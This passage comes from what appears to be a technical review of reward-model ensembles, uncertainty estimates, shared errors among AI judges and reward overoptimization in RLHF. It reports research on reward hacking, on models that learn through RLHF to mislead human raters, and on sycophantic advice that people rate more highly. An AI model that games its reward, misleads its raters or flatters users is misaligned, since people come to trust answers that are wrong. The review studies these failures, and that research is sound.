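Here $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among the models, $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among the human annotators, and $f$ increases with both. The inequality always holds if $f$ starts above the largest possible error, but then a small disagreement doesn't guarantee a small error. The inequality justifies a penalty only if $f$ is close to zero when everyone agrees, which is impossible if they all share a large error.

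The paper's experiments couldn't test whether penalizing disagreement gives false confidence. They use small grid worlds and simulated robots rather than language models. In a grid world, some squares are traps that give a high reward but are bad for the true objective. Three simulated annotators rate the squares. One gives stable ratings close to the truth, another rates the traps moderately high, and the third rates them erratically, so the annotators disagree about the traps by design.

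The method works well under these conditions. On the smallest grid, an ordinary agent hit the trap about 16 times at the end of training, while an agent that discounted uncertain rewards almost never did. When the discount left out the annotators' disagreement, the agent still hit the trap about four times. The paper explains that the model ensemble can reach "spurious agreement" about a deceptive reward, and that the annotators' disagreement then provides the missing uncertainty. It cannot do so when the annotators share a bias, and the paper acknowledges in its remarks on discrimination that the method then preserves that bias.

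Statisticians have long known that the spread of predictions leaves out part of the error. *DEUP* (2021) traces the point to a 1959 paper by Box and Draper, who held that bias matters at least as much as variance when planning experiments. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) concludes that ensemble estimates of epistemic uncertainty omit misspecification, the error caused by assuming the wrong model. It adds that papers on Bayesian neural networks rarely consider this error.

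A reward model can fit its raters perfectly and still be wrong about the target, so a flexible network does not rule out systematic error. *Beyond Pinball Loss* (2020) names misspecification as a source of systematic bias but sets it aside on the usual grounds that modern networks can fit almost anything. Jiménez and colleagues' point about regularization also counts against this defence.

### Other ways to estimate uncertainty

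*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) criticizes ensembles for the memory and computation they need, even when the members are small adapters, and seeks an uncertainty estimate that works with any trained reward model. An estimate that needs less memory and computation would be even more useful if it could also detect errors that ensembles miss.

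Low-rank adapter ensembles do not escape the problem, because their members share a starting model and usually the preference data as well.

Dropout uses one trained network to score the same response many times, switching off a different random selection of internal features each time, and measures how much the scores vary. If the network has learned to reward length through many features, switching off a few of them barely reduces the bonus for length, so the scores agree.

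Quantile models learn a range of possible rewards for each response, and a developer can optimize a low quantile instead of the mean. This helps when most raters share a bias but some don't. If 70% of raters like padding and 30% dislike it, a well-trained model's lowest quantiles can reflect the minority's view, which an average would hide. If nearly all raters like padding, even the low quantiles are high for padded responses.

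A Bayesian last layer keeps the language model fixed and treats only the final weights as uncertain. The language model turns each response into a list of numbers $z$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, the uncertainty of the reward is

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \sum_{\text{pairs}} (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top + \lambda I$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ belong to the preferred and rejected responses, and $\lambda$ now sets the strength of a regularization term. This is a distance-aware estimate: $u$ is small in directions in which many training pairs differed, and large in directions they rarely explored.

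Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in any pair leaves $H$ unchanged, so the uncertainty estimate depends on which responses the raters compared but not on which they chose. Raters who always picked the worse response would produce the same uncertainty as raters who always picked the better one.

Suppose 10,000 training pairs differ by one unit of length, and the model has learned an undeserved bonus of 0.2 per unit. Ignoring the regularization and any overlap between features, the uncertainty is $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 0.01 per unit. Subtracting twice the uncertainty still leaves a bonus of 0.18 per unit, however long the answer gets. A useful but rare feature, such as a worked counterexample, might differ in only 25 pairs and deserve a reward of 0.3 per unit. Its uncertainty is 0.2 per unit, and subtracting twice that turns the reward into a penalty of 0.1. A policy trained on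 the reduced score would learn to pad its answers and avoid counterexamples.

Distance-aware methods can flag a response that is unlike anything in the training data even if every reward model gives it the same high score, which a disagreement penalty cannot do. They can therefore catch some of the shared errors that appear when a policy moves far from its starting point. But they don't catch errors that the reward models learned from the training data, and they can't distinguish an unusual bad response from an unusual good one.

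### What good calibration means

Besides the two kinds of ensemble described earlier, *RewardUQ* tested dropout and the Bayesian last layer. The models trained on three preference datasets with 62,000 to 273,000 examples. The language models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but the adapters and dropout took too much compute to test above 4 billion.

In the comparison, a preference counts as confident if the intervals of plausible rewards for the two responses do not overlap. Confident correct preferences improve the ranking score, and confident mistakes worsen it.

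The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks on one dataset. Larger language models brought diminishing returns. The paper attributes this to overconfidence, because the models' confident correct preferences increased faster than their confident mistakes declined.

The four methods were similarly well calibrated. A reward model is calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives the first response an 80% chance of winning, that response wins about 80% of the time. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was typically below 10 percentage points. The test pairs came from RewardBench rather than the training datasets, so this is better evidence than calibration on held-out choices by the same raters would be.

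Calibration still depends on the labels. Like accuracy on held-out preferences, it can't reveal a bias that the training and test labels share.

A calibration figure is also an average over the audit distribution, which may contain few of the responses that an optimized policy produces. Suppose a model gives heavily padded answers a 95% chance of winning when they win 20% of the time. If they appear in one audit pair in a thousand, they add less than 0.1 percentage points to the average gap between predicted and actual win rates. If a policy then learns to pad and such answers make up half of all comparisons, they add 37.5 points. *RewardUQ* did not optimize a policy, so it did not test the four methods under such a shift.

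Interval calibration is an even weaker test on its own. It counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside the predicted bounds, so very wide intervals would pass without being useful. This is one reason to use a ranking score that also rewards confidence.

### Where disagreement does help

Disagreement is more useful when the scorers differ in more than their random seed. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on medical and scientific questions, using AI judges that rated its responses against written criteria. Their method, RaRE, uses two judges from different companies and ignores the responses on which the judges differ most, rather than penalizing disagreement.

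The training algorithm compares each response with others to the same prompt, encouraging those that score above the group's average and discouraging those below it. When the two ratings differ by more than a set fraction of the scale (30% in the medical experiments), RaRE gives the response the average reward of the rest of the group, so it has no influence on training. RaRE also gives more weight to a judge whose probabilities are concentrated on one rating.

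On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, the untrained model scored 0.257. Training with a single judge raised this to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. The pairs did as follows:

| Judges and how their ratings were combined | All responses kept | Disputed responses ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, plain mean | 0.307 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 | 0.364 |

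Neither pair beat the best single judge until the researchers dropped the disputed responses. GPT-4o mini was both a training judge and the benchmark's grader, so Liu and colleagues had a model from another developer regrade the answers. RaRE still came first, scoring 0.355 against 0.332 for the best single judge.

The gain is less certain elsewhere. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, but the difference was not statistically significant over five training runs. The effect of the threshold is also erratic. On a sample of 1,000 medical prompts, ignoring 5% of responses raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but ignoring 2% lowered it to 0.273 and ignoring 14% lowered it to 0.251. There is no obvious reason why ignoring 2% should hurt when ignoring 5% helps, so some of these differences may be chance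 variation between training runs.

The disputed responses show that the method removes structured errors that only one judge makes. In further runs that paired GPT-4o mini with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o mini gave the higher rating to 99.6% of the disputed responses. One response about medical ethics argued that doctors could override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, although the criteria explicitly required the opposite. GPT-4o mini rated it 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. GPT-4o mini's leniency is a structured error, but it appeared as disagreement because DeepSeek did not share it.

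Ignoring a disputed response is also milder than penalizing it. A penalty counts disagreement as evidence against the response, which is what lowered the sound answer's score in the example. Under RaRE, the sound answer would at worst have no influence. But a bad response also goes unpenalized when only one judge correctly condemns it. Liu and colleagues warn that the filter could discard cases where a single judge correctly notices a safety problem.

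They also state that RaRE does not remove biases the judges share, and their data contain a likely example. Before training, the model's answers averaged about 1,600 characters. Training with GPT-4o mini alone raised this to about 3,900, and training with DeepSeek-V3.1 alone raised it to about 4,300. Two judges who both reward length will seldom disagree about a long answer. Adding an explicit length penalty to the GPT-4o mini reward lowered the average to about 1,800 characters and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314, though the test put long answers at a disadvantage by cutting them off at 1,024 tokens. This correction relied on measuring length rather than on the judges' disagreement.

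## Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, and what an outside measurement adds

The length penalty in the medical experiments worked because the researchers measured length. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone could have shown that the judges overrated long answers.

### The identification limit

Write the score that model $j$ gives a response as

$$r_j = q + b_j + e_j$$

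where $q$ is the target quality, $b_j$ is the model's constant offset for the prompt, and $e_j$ is its error on this response. Choose any function $h$ of the response, such as a bonus for padding, that averages zero over the candidate responses. (A constant part would belong in the offsets.) Now suppose that the true quality is really $q + h$ and that every model's error is really $e_j - h$. The scores are then

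$$(q + h) + b_j + (e_j - h) = r_j$$

Every model still gives every response the same score as before, so the mean, the minimum, the disagreement and any other statistic calculated from the scores are unchanged. Only the quality and the shared error differ. Since $h$ can be anything, the scores are compatible with any shared error. Collecting more responses or adding more models doesn't help, because the equation holds for each response and each model separately.

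Take the sound answer and the padded answer that five models scored at 1.0 and 2.0 on average, and suppose the policy writes each half the time:

| | Sound answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Quality, if there is no shared error | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Quality, if the models share a taste for padding | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Shared error in that case | −0.75 | +0.75 |

Both explanations fit all ten scores exactly, but the padded answer is better under one and worse under the other. To decide between them, a developer needs either an anchor, which is a measurement of quality from outside the ensemble, or an assumption about how quality differs from error.

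### Assumptions in place of measurements

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) combines the scores of several AI judges by estimating the hidden factors that make those scores rise and fall together. It assumes that the strongest factor is quality and the others are biases. With 11 to 20 small language models as judges, the method's error on six rating datasets was on average 17% lower than that of the plain mean. On a set of peer reviews, one of the factors it classed as a bias correlated at 0.49 with the length of the review.

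The assumption fails when a bias affects the judges' scores more than quality does. If length has the largest effect on all the judges' scores, the method will treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues recognize this risk and suggest using a small set of human ratings as an anchor to check the choice of factor.

On subjective questions, the views that judges share may well differ from what people value. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. On whether the language was acceptable, the average correlation was 0.36 between two judges, 0.36 between two human raters, and only 0.21 between a judge and a human. The judges agreed with each other as much as the raters did, but their common view was different, and averaging more judges moved the scores towards that view instead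 of the raters'. The gap was much smaller for task quality, which raters could check against explicit requirements. The correlation there was 0.42 between a judge and a human, and 0.47 between two humans.

### How selection magnifies the remaining error

Averaging the ensemble leaves an error $z$ in the mean score of each candidate. Picking the highest score from $K$ candidates favours those with a large positive $z$. To limit the damage, Afrin and Shihab assume that $z$ is sub-Gaussian, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution:

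$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda z}\big] \le e^{\lambda^2 v/2} \quad \text{for every } \lambda$$

If $z$ is normal, $v$ is simply its variance. The largest of the $K$ errors satisfies $e^{\lambda \max z} \le \sum_k e^{\lambda z_k}$ for positive $\lambda$, because it is one of the terms in the sum. Taking expectations and then logarithms gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max z] \le \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

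The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K / v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. So, apart from the constant offset for the prompt, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most this much on average.

In the earlier example of five models with an error variance of 1 each, $v$ was 0.2 when the errors were independent and 0.6 when half the variance was shared. With 16 candidates, the bound is about 1.05 in the first case and 1.82 in the second. Adding models without limit would bring the first bound down to zero, but the second only to 1.67. The bound rises slowly with more candidates, and with 256 the second bound goes from 1.82 to 2.58.

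The quality lost has a similar bound. The winner scores at least as high as the candidate with the highest quality, so the quality lost cannot exceed the difference between their errors, which is at most $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average. The constant offset cancels because it affects both candidates equally.

These are upper limits, and typical values are much lower. If quality is normally distributed with variance 1 and independent of the error, the expected overstatement for $v = 0.6$ and 16 candidates is about 0.84, less than half the bound. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations of 120 settings, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the average quality loss never exceeded 12%.

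The value of $v$ is also specific to a particular source of candidates. The bound still holds if the search adapts to earlier scores, provided that the error has mean zero and light tails conditional on everything that has happened so far. Reinforcement learning can break that condition because it moves the policy towards responses that the reward models score too highly.

### What one anchor adds, and why two may be better

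A developer who wants to know $v$ has to compare the scores with an anchor. Most anchors are noisy. If an anchor gives $q + \eta_1$, subtracting it from the ensemble's mean score leaves $z - \eta_1$ instead of $z$. The anchor's noise enters every model's measured error equally, so it looks like a shared error. When this noise is independent of the ensemble's errors and has variance $\tau^2$, it adds $\tau^2$ to the measured variance of the mean's error but doesn't change the disagreement.

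A second anchor, reporting $q + \eta_2$, can remove this false component. Instead of squaring one measured error, the developer calculates the covariance of the two:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z - \eta_1,\, z - \eta_2) = \mathrm{Var}(z) - \mathrm{Cov}(z,\eta_1) - \mathrm{Cov}(z,\eta_2) + \mathrm{Cov}(\eta_1,\eta_2)$$

If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's, the last three terms are zero and only $\mathrm{Var}(z)$ remains. Afrin and Shihab simulated this for four models with a true value of 0.625:

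| Variance of each anchor's noise | Estimate from one anchor | Estimate from two anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| 0.5 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
| 1 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

With the noisiest single anchor, the four models would appear to be worth 1.2 independent models, when they are really worth 1.6.

A small amount of random noise in the reference labels may do little harm. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) randomly flipped up to 10% of the labels they used to measure the errors of ten AI judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors rose only from 0.208 to 0.226.

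Related anchors are more dangerous than noisy ones because they can hide the shared error completely. In the simulated ensemble, 0.5 of the 0.625 is shared error and 0.125 is what remains of the individual errors. If one anchor has the same shared error as the ensemble, $\mathrm{Cov}(z,\eta_1)$ is 0.5 and the estimate falls to 0.125, which omits the shared error, even if the other anchor is perfect. The estimate is also 0.125 if both anchors have the shared error. It is therefore better to use an exact checker alone, because pairing it with a related judge can only make the estimate worse.

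A good anchor can also help correct a shared error. *Wrong Together* (2026) reports on language models that simulate users in different countries. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and 65% of this shared part was the same in every country. Correcting for the bias on each question, as measured against real data from seven countries, therefore reduced the average error in other countries from 0.194 to 0.129. A correction taken from unrelated questions raised the error to 0.246.

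### Tests on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of using five reward models: three based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems from GSM8K, and each method selected one answer per problem. Averaging the models' scores gave a correct answer on 12 problems. Taking the minimum score, penalizing disagreement, and weighting the models by their error covariances each gave 13. CARE gave 11, and the single model that had done best on separate problems gave 9. None of these differences from the mean was statistically significant.

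This is weak evidence that the rules are equally good. Only 44 of the 120 problems had any correct answer among the 32, because the language model solved just 3% of the items. A modest advantage for one rule could easily have gone unnoticed.

Using an ensemble did help. The mean of five models chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and clearly reduced score inflation. In a separate test with two language models as generators, using four reward models instead of one reduced overstatement by 33% and 46%, respectively, but reduced quality loss by only 10% and 16%. That test measured quality with another reward model, so its figures depend on an imperfect measure.

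Labels can also help choose the rule for combining judges' votes. When Hossain and colleagues added shared mistakes to the votes, the best rule depended on whether most judges or only a small group made the mistakes. They therefore trained a program to choose a voting rule using a small set of trusted examples. It chose a plain majority vote on all eight datasets of factual claims, each with 100 human-labelled examples.

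Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn anchor measurements into a certificate, a guaranteed limit on how much quality the search can lose. For each of $m$ prompts, they took two answers and calculated how much the measured error differed between them, once with each anchor. Half the average product of the two differences estimates the variance of the error. To allow for chance, they then added a correction of

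$$4\sqrt{\frac{\log 40}{2m}}$$

where the 4 comes from the range of the scores and the 40 from a 2.5% risk of error.

With 80 pairs, the correction was about 0.61, while the typical estimate was 0.017. The certificate was valid in all 855 combinations of models, rules and search sizes, but its limit on the loss of quality was always 1, the full difference between a correct and a wrong answer, which is known without any data. Because the correction shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs, $m$, reducing it to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

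The certificate combined an exact answer checker with a learned reward model. If that reward model shared errors with the ensemble, the estimate of 0.017 may be too low, although given the size of the correction, this does not matter in practice.

### Which anchors are credible

Exact checkers are the most credible anchors because they work by a different mechanism from a learned judge. A program that compares a final answer with the known solution gives no extra credit for length or confidence. However, it can't assess whether the explanation was clear or distinguish between candidates that all fail. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, none of the programs in Afrin and Shihab's test passed, so the checker gave every candidate the same result.

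Held-out judges can score anything, but their independence is doubtful. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models, one based on Llama and one on Mistral, as possible anchors. On GSM8K, the models' scores correlated at 0.42, and when at least one of eight candidate answers was correct, the models ranked a correct one first in 73% and 66% of cases. On open-ended prompts, their scores correlated at −0.21. Two anchors that each measured quality plus unrelated noise would correlate positively, so at least one of these must have been measuring something else, but the scores don't show which. The measured loss of quality on the open-ended prompts also depended on the anchor, at 4.0 with one and 7.3 with the other.

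Fresh human labels come from the people whose judgment the reward model is supposed to learn, but optimization can make responses harder to judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming tasks, while the model became no better at the tasks. Hurried raters are likely to accept the same wrong answers that a reward model trained on hurried ratings scores highly.

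Taste and sycophancy are the hardest cases because no program can check them. Ratings of taste are also noisy. In the study of Indian languages, the correlation between raters was 0.36, which implies that the individual part of their judgments has about 1.8 times the variance of the part they share, if the individual parts are independent. With two people rating each response, the two-anchor method can remove the individual part. The method can't show whether the raters' shared taste is an error, because that depends on how the developer defines the target.

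With sycophancy, the person giving the rating is also the person being flattered. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,604 participants read or received advice about a personal conflict from an AI that either took the user's side or did not. In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic advice about 9% higher, although it made them less willing to repair the relationship. If a reward model learns from such ratings, using more of them as the outside measurement will hide the error they share.

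Cheng and colleagues used a better standard to measure how often AI models take the user's side. They collected 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing posts where the community had decided that they were. On average, eleven AI models still told the user that they were not at fault in 51% of cases. The forum's members had no reason to feel flattered by these answers, so their verdicts should not share this error. The verdicts may have other errors, since they reflect the norms of one largely American community.

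OpenAI had a similarly independent view from expert testers before it released the sycophantic GPT‑4o update. It later concluded that the testers had been picking up on a blind spot in its other measurements.

### What heavy-tailed errors would change

The bound $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ assumes light tails. If a developer knows only the variance, the guarantee weakens to $\sqrt{vK}$. For $v = 0.6$, this gives 3.1 with 16 candidates and 12.4 with 256, instead of 1.82 and 2.58.

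A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every $t > 0$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the reward has such a tail, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the tail comes from the error and not from the quality, this policy may be no better than the reference.

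Suppose the chance that a response's reward exceeds $x$ is $x^{-3}$ for large $x$. A policy that picks a response with a reward above 1,000 one time in a thousand gains at least 1 point on average, at a KL divergence of only 0.013. Picking a response with a reward above a million one time in a million gains at least as much, at a divergence of about 0.00003. A KL penalty hardly discourages such a policy, because it behaves normally almost all the time. With normally distributed rewards, the same strategy requires a larger divergence as the threshold rises.

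Best-of-n is less exposed, since its KL divergence depends on the number of candidates. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that the reward bound for best-of-n grows as $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$, where $\theta$ is 2 for tails like those of a normal distribution and smaller for heavier tails. Going from 16 candidates to 256 multiplies the bound by 1.4 when $\theta$ is 2 and by 4 when $\theta$ is 0.5.

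Quality can still suffer. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what happens to the average quality of the winner as the number of candidates grows, for bounded quality and errors that don't depend on it. The outcome turns on how strongly an extreme score points to a good response. For errors of scale 1, one can calculate how much more likely a given score is for a response of quality 1 than for one of quality 0:

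| Error distribution | Score of 10 | Score of 100 | Quality of the winner as candidates increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 13,000 times | about $10^{43}$ times | Rises towards the best possible |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | Levels off above the average |
| Power law, density falling as $x^{-4}$ | 1.5 times | 1.04 times | Returns to the average |

Under the power law, a very high score is almost entirely a sign of a very large error.

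The two real reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light-tailed rewards. When they searched for high-reward text, the highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and increased the average reward by less than 0.03 points. However, their search covered a tiny part of all possible text, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the error is also light-tailed.

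Light-tailed error does not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises quality without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality is unbounded. But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, and Kwa and colleagues think this was most likely because the error depended on quality. Gui and colleagues show that even a slight dependence can cause this. If errors are normal and average zero at every level of quality, but vary most among bad responses, then picking the highest-scoring of enough candidates gives worse responses on average than picking at random, because the highest scores go to bad responses with large positive errors.

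Detecting such a failure requires labels for the responses that selection favours. Suppose one response in a thousand is bad and gets the highest possible score. An audit of 100 random responses has a 90% chance of including no bad responses, but best-of-n with 1,000 candidates will return a bad one 63% of the time.

Gui and colleagues looked for failures of this kind in 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 pairings of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than the average response. All six were on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. In one of them, using Starling-7B to choose from 32 programs instead of taking one at random lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points.

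They then tested how well different measurements could predict where a smaller number of candidates would give better results, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.983 for the quality of the top-scoring responses, measured on separate labelled data, and 0.972 for ordinary ranking accuracy. Both measurements require knowing which answers are correct. The result for the spread of the highest scores, which needs no labels, was 0.355.

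## Whether models from different families make different errors

The members of a seed ensemble share a starting model and training dataset, so an obvious remedy is to combine model families from different developers, such as Llama and Gemma.

Most of the large studies of errors across families tested language models that answer questions or judge other models' answers, not reward models. Their results apply best to errors of knowledge and reasoning, because a reward model starts as a language model and can inherit its misconceptions. They are weaker evidence about preferences for long or flattering answers, which reward models learn partly from preference labels and which multiple-choice questions don't test.

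### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 349 language models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and how 71 models answered 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong options, they would have matched 12.7% and 33% of the time.

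Random choice is a weak baseline for judging agreement on wrong answers, because question writers include tempting wrong options, and two people with the same misconception would pick the same one. The cause of the agreement matters less for a reward model, because a policy can gain reward from a tempting wrong answer whatever makes it tempting.

How often two models made the same error depended more on their accuracy than on whether they came from the same company. In a regression on the HELM data, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both got wrong. Coming from the same company added 2 percentage points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rose to about 74%. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company added 7 points and a shared base architecture added 8.

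Models from different companies can also be near-duplicates. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy:

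$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

$c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is that probability for independent models of the same accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 81% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, $\kappa$ is 0.46.

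Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. A developer who takes the best model from each company may therefore get less diversity than the number of companies suggests. Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, so the size of the effect among current models is uncertain.

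### Judges that resemble the model they judge

A scorer's errors can also overlap with the policy's. Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. After they controlled for the judged models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

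Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Kim and colleagues show how this arises when a judge's own answers serve as the answer key. The judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and rejects a right answer to any question it gets wrong itself. It therefore tends to overrate models less accurate than itself and underrate more accurate ones.

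Neither experiment trained a policy on the judges' marks. But if a reward model has the same blind spots as the policy, training will reward the policy for mistakes it already makes. Adding a reward model from another family helps only if the new model recognizes those mistakes.

### A panel of nine judges

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent information a mixed panel provides. Nine language models from seven families judged 1,000 items in each of four tests. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. For these three tests, the majority view of 100 human annotators counts as correct. In the fourth, RewardBench, they chose the better of two responses, as a reward model does.

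| Test | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges | Majority vote | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The effective number of independent judges comes from the same formula as for reward models. On RewardBench, nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones, and adding more judges with the same average correlation would not raise that number above 2.3.

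The panel still had some value. On MNLI the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the majority vote gained 4.5 points over a judge picked at random. The best judge matched or beat the majority vote in three of the four tests and came close in the fourth, but identifying that judge requires labelled examples.

On MNLI, errors were only slightly less correlated between judges from different families than between judges from the same family, at about 0.39 versus 0.44. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93, because the most accurate judges tended to fail on the same hard items. The difference in correlation between same-family and cross-family pairs was larger on RewardBench, at 0.11, so mixing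 families may reduce shared errors more for preference judgments than for sentence pairs.

All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and 29 of those labels were wrong. A check for disagreement would have missed all 29 errors. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

Some of the MNLI errors are debatable, because the human annotators often disagreed. Nine judges who share a defensible minority reading would appear to share a mistake. This can't explain the RewardBench result, where the correct choices are fixed and the correlation was the highest of the four. All nine judges there also tended to favor whichever response came first, despite an instruction to ignore the order.

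Kohli's judges were general language models following a prompt. When reward models are trained on the same set of preference labels, their errors have another common cause, so combining reward models from different families could help even less.

### What a lower correlation is worth

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families reduces false agreement, where both models accept a false claim. They used 15 openly available language models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, and five datasets of true and false claims. The datasets covered simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, logical implication and film reviews.

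The formula given earlier for the rate of false agreement has two parts. The first is the product of the two models' rates of accepting false claims, which is the overlap that independent errors would produce. Only the second part shrinks when the correlation falls. If both models accept 10% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, the rate of false agreement is 0.01 + 0.36 × 0.09, or 4.2%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 only reduces it to 3.3%.

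Making both models slightly more accurate reduces false agreement as much as using models from different families. If each model accepts 8% of false claims and the correlation stays at 0.36, false agreement is also 3.3%. Using a second model from another family can increase false agreement if that model is less accurate. If it accepts 15% of false claims, false agreement is 4.3%, even though the correlation is lower, at 0.26.

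Gorbett and colleagues measured a drop from 0.36 to 0.26 when they moved from pairs of models within a family to pairs across families. They used probes, simple classifiers trained to separate true claims from false ones using a model's internal activations. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe fits the boundary by logistic regression.

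| Probe | Error correlation within a family | Error correlation across families | False agreement within a family | False agreement across families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

This comparison is partly biased against mixed pairs, because two of the five families contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs. Without those two models, logistic probes gave the same rate of false agreement for mixed pairs and same-family pairs (8.4%), while mass-mean probes gave a rate about one percentage point lower for mixed pairs. That difference was no longer statistically significant among models of similar size.

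False agreement varied far more than this between individual pairs, from less than 1% to 29%. Choosing the pair with the least correlated errors was a poor way to find one with low false agreement. That pair had 4.9% false agreement on simple facts, compared with 0.6% for the best pair, and 12.8% on reading comprehension, compared with 6.3%. The least correlated pairs contained weaker models, whose extra errors outweighed the benefit of lower correlation.

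Reading a model's activations instead of its yes-or-no answers did not make errors more independent either. When both methods labeled statements true at the same rate, mass-mean probes cut false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all of that drop came from higher accuracy, and the correlation between errors did not fall.

In these experiments, models accept or reject claims, whereas a reward model gives graded scores. The arithmetic still applies whenever two scorers can each be either right or wrong, such as when choosing the better of two responses. But the specific correlations may not apply to reward models, especially for errors of taste.

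### Using contradictions to detect shared errors

Some shared errors are detectable without labels. For example, exactly one of the claims "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. Gorbett and colleagues use the term "consistency floor" for the fraction of claim pairs where both models accept both claims, which is a guaranteed minimum for the rate of false agreement.

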